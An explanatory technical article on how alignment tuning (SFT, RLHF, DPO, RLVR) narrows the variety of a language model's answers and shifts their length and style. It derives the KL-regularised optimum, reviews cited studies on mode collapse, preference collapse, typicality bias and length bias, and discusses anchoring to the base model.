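# Style drift and loss of response variety in alignment tuning, and re-anchoring to the base model

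## From base model to assistant: the training steps and the anchor

Alignment tuning is the training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. It follows pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. People usually prefer a tuned model's answers by a wide margin, but tuning also often makes answers to the same prompt more alike, shifts their length and style, and weakens some of the pretrained model's abilities. One way to limit these side effects is to use an anchor, an earlier model that the new one is kept close to during training. Re-anchoring means renewing that tie, and the term covers two operations that work in opposite directions.

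### The base model

The base model is the model after pretraining and before any tuning. It has been trained only to continue text, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, produced only Bush's name and his dates in office.

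Both models had learned the fact. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, attributes the difference between them to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is not the same task as following a user's instructions. *RLSR* (2025) lists repetition and simple extension of the prompt as typical failures of base models. So a base model's answers vary a great deal, but part of that variety comes from failures like these.

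### What each training step does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and train the model to give those answers a higher probability, one token at a time:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability it assigns to the example's next token $y_i$, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<i}$. The formula does not reward other good answers to the same prompt, and it has no term for distance from the base model. InstructGPT's examples came from about 40 contractors and covered about 13,000 prompts. Today's datasets are far larger, and much of their text is written by other models.

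Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model to score preferred answers higher. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last step, the SFT model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model's weights to raise the score. The feedback applies to a whole answer and, unlike SFT examples, includes answers to avoid.

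Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons, but without a separate reward model or sampling. Its formula is easier to understand after the shared objective below.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, such as by matching a mathematical answer or running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied this directly to a base model without SFT, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within its reasoning, so DeepSeek added SFT and a preference-based reward when training its successor.

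The order of the training steps varies between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a common sequence of SFT, DPO and then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses this sequence for two lines of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. A third line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and then a final alignment stage. A finding about the effect of DPO therefore depends on which steps came before it.

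### The shared objective

RLHF and DPO both start from one objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows (with small changes of notation):

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

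The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model generates. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the anchor. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were rare under the reference. Beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a small beta lets the model move far for a little extra reward. Some papers write $1/\eta$ instead of $\beta$. The objective has an exact optimal solution, which reweights the reference model's answers by their reward.

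Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers among the kinds that the reward model scores accurately, and it is meant to preserve variety, so that the model does not settle on a single high-scoring answer. A large part of this subject is how well the penalty preserves variety.

Implementations apply the KL penalty differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the reward at the end of the answer and a KL penalty on each token. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this penalty may discourage long answers, whatever their content, because it accumulates token by token. DeepSeek instead put the KL term directly into the loss, with a coefficient of only 0.001.

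DPO reaches the same objective by another route. Rafailov and colleagues solve for the reward in terms of the model that would be optimal for it, and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on pairs of answers, with $y_w$ the preferred one and $y_l$ the rejected one. Let $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the amount by which the model's log-probability for an answer exceeds the reference model's. The loss is then:

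$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The loss decreases as the preferred answer becomes more probable compared with the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Each update gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) note in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that both probabilities usually fall during training.

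### Winning more comparisons with fewer answers

The usual measure of success is the win rate: the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's. The number means little without the judge and the rival. Ouyang and colleagues used human labelers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Most later work uses a language model as judge because it is cheaper. Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4 in this role. (Some benchmarks also report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' liking for long answers.)

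An invented example shows what the measure misses. Each model answers the prompt "Write the opening line of a story about a lighthouse" four times.

| Sample | Before tuning | After tuning | Judge prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The lamp had been out for nine days before anyone in the village mentioned it. | On a lonely cliff above the sea, old Elias lit the lamp one last time. | Before |
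| 2 | lighthouse story for kids page 1 of 3 next | At the edge of a lonely sea, old Elias climbed the stairs to light the lamp. | After |
| 3 | My sister sold the lighthouse to a dentist. | High above the restless sea, old Elias lit the lamp, as he had for forty years. | After |
| 4 | It was a lighthouse and it was tall and there was a man. | On the last night of autumn, old Elias lit the lamp above the lonely sea. | After |

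The tuned model wins three of the four comparisons (75%) while giving essentially the same answer each time. Tuning removed some worthless variety (sample 2), but also some that was useful (sample 3). The judge never compares two answers from the same model, so the repetition doesn't lower the model's win rate.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model can often do well on both win rate and accuracy while always giving the same response, as long as that response is good. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, for a random persona 10,000 times, it generated the first name Astrid more than 10% of the time.

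The same pattern appears at larger scale in the Olmo 3 models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt in a set of story-writing tasks. The final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, while variety in meaning fell by about 63%. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons, which is consistent with their training not rewarding stories. The judge was a language model, so the 97% does not measure human readers' taste, but the fall in variety does not depend on the judge.

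### Variety, style and ability

Papers on what models lose in tuning often treat three different changes as one. These changes can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Loss of response variety means that a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike, so no one can detect it from a single answer. Each tuned line in the table is acceptable on its own, and the problem is visible only when you compare the lines in the column.

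Style drift is a systematic change in length, formatting, wording or tone that the task did not call for. It can happen without any loss of variety. If a model's stories all double in length but still have different plots, only its style has drifted. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, but its accuracy on hard mathematics also rose, so it would be odd to count that growth simply as drift. Its switching between English and Chinese is a clearer case. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

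Loss of ability means that the tuned model does worse at something the base model could do. Ouyang and colleagues found it in reading comprehension, choosing sensible sentence endings and French-to-English translation, and called it an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, without lowering labelers' ratings. A model can lose ability without changing its style, and it can lose variety while still answering correctly, as when it gives 16 near-identical answers that are all correct.

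### Which model is the anchor

The objective does not fix which model serves as the reference, and researchers have used different ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the reference as a copy of the model at the start of training, which may be a pretrained or an SFT model. In most of the literature it is the SFT model. InstructGPT's penalty measured distance from the SFT model, the *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook describes that choice as frequent, and Gorbatovski and colleagues describe it as usual.

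Rafailov and colleagues use the phrase "base reference policy", which can suggest the base model, but they identify it in the same sentence as the initial SFT model. When no SFT model is available, they make a reference by training on the preferred answers, so even the fallback is a tuned model.

Suppose a base model gives each of four plots a 25% probability, and SFT changes these probabilities to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. If the SFT model is the reference, a later model with the same probabilities has a KL divergence of zero from it and incurs no penalty, however large beta is. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.45 (in natural-log units). Anchoring a model to its reference therefore does not necessarily keep it close to the base model, and a strict penalty can preserve a narrowing that SFT has already caused.

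The anchor can also move. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the reference is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the RLHF phase, which is the SFT model in the first round. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reference changes more often, with the latest model replacing it every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps from the base model, so any direct penalty for leaving the base model would have ended after the first 400. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no such anchor because it uses no KL penalty.

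Mixing in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues did, ties the model more loosely to the base model, through its training data rather than its probabilities. Which data this term uses needs checking in each paper. *Safe RLHF* includes a term of the same name but computes it on the SFT data, because the pretraining data was unavailable.

### Two opposite operations called re-anchoring

A reference reset moves the anchor towards the model in training. Gorbatovski and colleagues define two forms. Their hard update copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps. Their soft update blends the two at every step:

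$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The blend applies to the models' weights, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reference follows the model. Immediately after a hard update, the model and its reference are identical, so the KL divergence between them is zero and the model can move away again. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that this lets the model move further from the SFT model, and they don't consider distance bad in itself if quality improves.

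A pull-back moves the model towards the anchor. In its simplest form it averages the current weights with those of an earlier model:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{earlier}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, and $\lambda = 1$ restores the earlier model. Like the soft update, a pull-back averages two sets of weights, but it changes the model in training and keeps the anchor fixed. A reset lets the model move further from its starting point, whereas a pull-back moves it closer. The target of a pull-back matters as much as its strength, because the SFT model already contains whatever changes SFT made, and the base model may not answer the question.

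## Why optimising for wins narrows the range of answers

The shared objective scores answers one at a time, so giving different answers to the same prompt doesn't raise a model's score. The KL penalty counteracts this, but at the strengths developers usually choose, the optimal solution can still put nearly all the probability on one answer. Researchers often call the result mode collapse, because a peak in a distribution is called a mode. Raters' preferences and the training process itself can narrow the answers further.

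### Reward without a penalty

Without the penalty, the objective for a single prompt is just the expected reward:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

The objective is the average reward, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. An average can't exceed its largest item, so a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the answer with the highest reward. Suppose three opening lines for a story have rewards of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. A model that uses each line a third of the time averages 0.79, and a model that only uses the first averages 0.80. The gain is only 0.01, but nothing in the objective offsets it. If two answers tie for first place, every mixture of them scores the same, so the objective gives no reason to keep both.

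Against a fixed rival, a model's win rate is the average of its answers' chances of winning, so the model maximises it by always giving the answer most likely to win.

Better measurement of preferences does not solve this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers that split raters 51% to 49%, with a reward model that captures the split perfectly. The optimal model gives the majority's answer every time. (This assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact maximum.)

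### The optimum with a KL penalty

Let $J(\pi)$ be the shared objective for a single prompt: the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. Its solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

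The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take the logarithm of the first formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substitute that into $J$, and the reference model cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Training on this objective therefore amounts to fitting the model to a fixed target distribution determined by the reward, the reference model and beta.

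The constant $Z$ also drops out when one compares two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When beta is very large, the last term vanishes and the model stays at the reference. As beta approaches zero, any difference in reward outweighs the reference, and the model behaves as if there were no penalty. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten. A value of beta therefore means little unless you also know the scale of the rewards.

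### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this optimum does to disagreement among raters. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of raters prefers A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward satisfies $\exp(r(A) - r(B)) = p/(1-p)$. Putting this into the optimum gives:

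$$\pi^*(A) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\, p^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(B) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(B)\, (1-p)^{1/\beta}$$

The model raises the raters' shares to the power $1/\beta$. This also holds for more than two answers if each answer's share is the fraction of raters who like it best and one reward function can describe the raters' preferences. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the result applies to both.

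Suppose a reference model gives A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With beta at 1, the tuned model's odds of giving A are 60 to 40, which matches the raters. With beta at 0.1 and the same rater preferences, the odds are $(60/40)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. At a beta of 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. At 0.01, even a 51% majority becomes about 98%.

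Many of these preferences are trivial. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, raters have only a faint preference between two synonyms, but the optimal model still uses one of them nearly every time. Their geometry example has more practical consequences. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. A model that has collapsed onto synthetic methods may fail at a problem that needs coordinates, however many attempts it gets.

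Some sharpening is useful, though. In the HH-RLHF preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Where it is, favouring the majority filters out mistakes, as a vote does. In their tests on mathematics, ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems than versions trained to keep more variety, and fell behind only on hard problems with many attempts. But the reward doesn't show whether a 60/40 split reflects error or a real difference in taste, and the formula treats both the same way.

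The formula also describes a perfectly trained model, and real training usually stops well before that point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of its random personas Astrid, which is a strong bias towards one name but far below 98%. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because the training target stays the same.

### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

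A KL penalty appears to guarantee mathematically that this narrowing cannot happen. The exponential in the optimum is never zero, so every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a reference model that gives every answer a non-zero probability, and concludes that a model trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse to a single answer or a small set.

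The first half of that conclusion is correct, but the second depends on what counts as collapse. The proof gives no useful lower bound on an answer's probability, and people judge a model's variety from a handful of samples. If the model gives answer B with probability $q$, the chance of seeing B at least once in $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-q)^N$. The table applies this formula to the 60/40 example with an even reference.

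| Beta | Probability of A | Chance of any B in 16 samples | Samples for an even chance of any B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 99.97% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 86% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 24% | 41 |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.5% | about 2,300 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

At a beta of 0.1, three out of four sets of 16 samples contain only answer A, even though 40% of raters preferred B. At 0.01, B still has a positive probability, but nobody will ever see it. (Many systems also discard the least likely tokens when they generate text, which can remove B altogether.)

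A larger beta keeps a wider range of answers, including poor ones. In a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a strong penalty preserved more of the high-reward answers but also left more probability on the poor ones. The penalty pulls the model towards the whole reference distribution, including the answers that tuning should remove.

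### Unequal and equal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the objective has a diverse solution, given unlimited computing power and perfect training. They call a solution diverse when every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they use the ratio formula above to check whether this holds.

When the reference model produces two answers equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 with a KL penalty weight (beta) of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with a simple bonus for randomness leads to the same exponential gap in probability.

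When the reference model also favours one of the answers, beta determines which is more likely after tuning. In one of their examples, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the reference model produces the first about 6.7 times as often. The two become equally likely only when beta is about 0.13. The first is more likely above that value, and the second below it. At a beta of 0.01, the formula makes the second answer about ten billion times as likely as the first. To keep the answers varied, a single setting of beta would have to balance every pair of good answers to every prompt.

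Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where each correct answer usually earns 1 and each wrong answer 0. The reward term in the ratio formula is then zero for any two correct answers, which leaves:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal model, whatever the penalty weight beta is. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the same for the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula and is reputed to preserve variety.

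The paper's title makes this result sound worse than it is. A model that keeps a 15-to-1 ratio is not diverse by the paper's definition, but it keeps all the variety among correct answers that its reference had. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum never makes a correct answer less likely than it was under the reference, because the probability taken from wrong answers is shared among the correct ones in proportion to their reference probabilities. If correct answers do disappear in this kind of training, the cause must be the training process rather than the optimum.

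Answers that earn equal reward can disappear during training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. They repeated the training with several beta values and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. The optimum would have kept the original ratio between the numbers, so these runs lost more variety than the objective required.

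Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. (The anchor in this name is an answer, not a model.) The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most probable. Every good answer then receives this reward:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

A good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference. Substituting this reward into the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers end up equally probable. In the number task, many MARA runs learned to give 1 and 2 almost equally often.

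The gains were less clear in open-ended chat, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model. The better version of MARA, which makes good answers equally probable, raised the count of functionally distinct answers from 4.01 to 4.62, while ordinary training with the GRPO algorithm lowered it to 3.96. But both methods lowered a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0.220 to 0.193.

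### The feedback loop during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for collapse between equally good answers. Expected return is another name for the expected reward with which this section began. They study a simplified learner that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and improves by small steps in the direction that raises its expected reward. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of outcome $i$, and let $a_i$ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the learner's current average reward. The ratio between two outcomes then changes as follows:

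$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

An outcome's push is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so a common outcome gets a larger push than a rare one of the same quality. Suppose a learner gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows, which increases A's push relative to B's and widens the gap further.

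Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under this objective, even when rewards are equal. However, the loop slows as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward rises and the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. And if every outcome has the same reward from the start, every advantage is zero and the model does not change.

The second qualification concerns the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues state that the equation holds with or without KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a penalty inside the objective changes that objective, and the derivation above shows that the new one has a single optimum, which preserves the reference ratio between answers with equal reward. Their description of the penalty as opposing the pressure to collapse and needing careful tuning is easier to defend. When beta is very small, the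 penalty pulls only weakly towards the reference ratio. That would fit the number experiment, although GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by its current probability. A rare outcome receives more reward each time it appears, which exactly offsets its appearing less often. In the simplified setting, if no reward is negative, the learner ends up giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good outcomes become equally common, and an outcome with half the reward appears half as often. MARA, by contrast, gives the same probability to everything above its threshold.

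Sinha and colleagues built this correction into GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose seven of eight answers are "1", one is "2", and all earn a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are then about 1.14 for each "1" and 8 for the "2". Ordinary GRPO would score all eight answers the same, so they would provide no training signal.

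One test of the method used a grid where an agent earns a reward that depends on where it stops. The two-dimensional version has four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO concentrated on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness, while the corrected version found all four and reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was much smaller in four dimensions, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

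The method suits grids because outcomes repeat and a program can count them. Among sixteen stories, almost never will two be identical word for word, so each would have the same frequency and the scaling would change nothing. To use the method for writing, a developer would first need a way to decide which stories count as the same.

### Preference collapse

A small beta can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model's choice of answer. Xiao and colleagues describe a different failure, preference collapse, in which the reference model's bias toward some answers overrides the raters' preferences. This can happen even when beta is 1, the value at which tuning would reproduce those preferences exactly if the reference model gave each answer equal probability.

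One of their illustrations is a request to suggest a drink. To use invented numbers, suppose the reference model answers "coffee" 99% of the time and "tea" 1% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer tea. With beta at 1, the optimum weights each answer by its reference probability multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it. Tea gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.6 and coffee a weight of 0.99 × 0.4, so the tuned model suggests tea only 1.5% of the time. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability, however much raters like it.

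Lowering beta weakens the reference's influence, but it also brings back the amplification of majorities. With beta at 0.1, the model suggests tea 37% of the time, and with beta at 0.05, it does so 97% of the time. A beta of about 0.08 would match the raters' 60% for this prompt, but a different imbalance in the reference would need a different beta. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias, so they propose a separate entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading probability across answers. Because the result depends on what the reference already produces, there is also a reason to move the reference during training.

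Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. One answer's share was usually close to 0% or 100%, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

These extreme ratios support the mathematics more than the claim about lost opinions. A model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers usually have far lower probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a likely cause of the ratios. Two wordings of the same view can differ in probability by a factor of billions. The drinks example depends on the total probability of all answers that suggest tea, however they are worded, and the experiment did not measure such totals.

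### Raters' preference for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward reflects how familiar an answer sounds as well as how good it is, and that this would narrow the model's range even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. The paper calls this typicality bias. The argument draws on findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The title refers to the paper's remedy, a prompt that asks the model for several answers with a probability for each.

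Their model adds typicality to an answer's true usefulness, leaving out random noise:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The reference here is a base model, whose probability for a text serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

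If one answer is 15 times as likely as an equally good one under the reference model, that ratio stays at 15 to 1 without the typicality bias. With the bias, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the ratio becomes 225 to 1. Jokes and stories are especially exposed to this effect because many different answers may be about equally good, and typicality then determines which ones the model favours.

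To look for the bias in real ratings, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

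The result shows that raters favoured more probable text, but not why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable judgement of quality. One also cannot put 0.57 directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

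Collecting more ratings would not remove a preference that most raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data, but its experiments on supervised fine-tuning show that tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. Depending on the model and dataset, the answers could be less or more varied than the target data, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to it in either case.

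Traits other than typicality can enter the reward the same way. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, dividing by a small beta magnifies that preference too, so the model's style shifts as its range of answers narrows.

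## How length, formatting and wording drift

When judges slightly favour longer answers, bullet points or certain words, alignment tuning can magnify that preference, much as it turns a small majority among raters into near-certainty. Researchers have studied length most closely because it is easy to count.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Length drift starts with the judges, who tend to prefer longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred answer in a pair was also the longer one. The figure was 55.7% for WebGPT (questions answered at length, rated by people), 59.6% for Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% for RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and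 colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 compared several models with a fixed rival. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

The reward model then learns the preference for longer answers and may exaggerate it. When Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to each WebGPT prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72, although the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the original comparisons. The reward model learned very little from most training pairs. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won, so a small set of easy examples had a disproportionate effect.

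DPO has no separate reward model, but it can learn the same feature directly. At the start of training the model is identical to its reference, so every pair has equal weight. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give the gradient of the loss at that point:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

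Training moves against this gradient, towards features the preferred answers share and away from those the rejected ones share. If the preferred answers are longer on average, training also pushes the model towards longer answers.

Optimisation then amplifies the preference for length. Suppose the reward contains a small bonus $c$ for each token. The optimum multiplies an answer's probability under the reference model by an extra factor of $\exp(c|y|/\beta)$, where $|y|$ is its length in tokens. If $c$ is 0.001 and two otherwise equally good answers differ by 100 tokens, judges prefer the longer one about 52.5% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, tuning multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by 7.4, or by 55 if the difference is 200 tokens.

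The tuned model's style can also carry over into the next round of training, because developers often use model-written answers for SFT. *SCAR* (2024) reports that answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo often shared one structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while answers from many people varied more. An SFT model trained on such text learns this style before preference tuning begins. If that model is also the reference, the KL penalty helps preserve the style.

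### Early evidence on length

Singhal and colleagues tuned Llama-7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on each of the three datasets. The table compares the SFT model with the tuned model. The last two columns give win rates against the SFT model, one for tuning with the ordinary reward model and the other for tuning with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

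| Dataset | Tokens per answer, SFT | Tokens per answer, PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, gains within bands made up only about 2% of the total rise in reward. This figure is rough because few SFT and PPO answers were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

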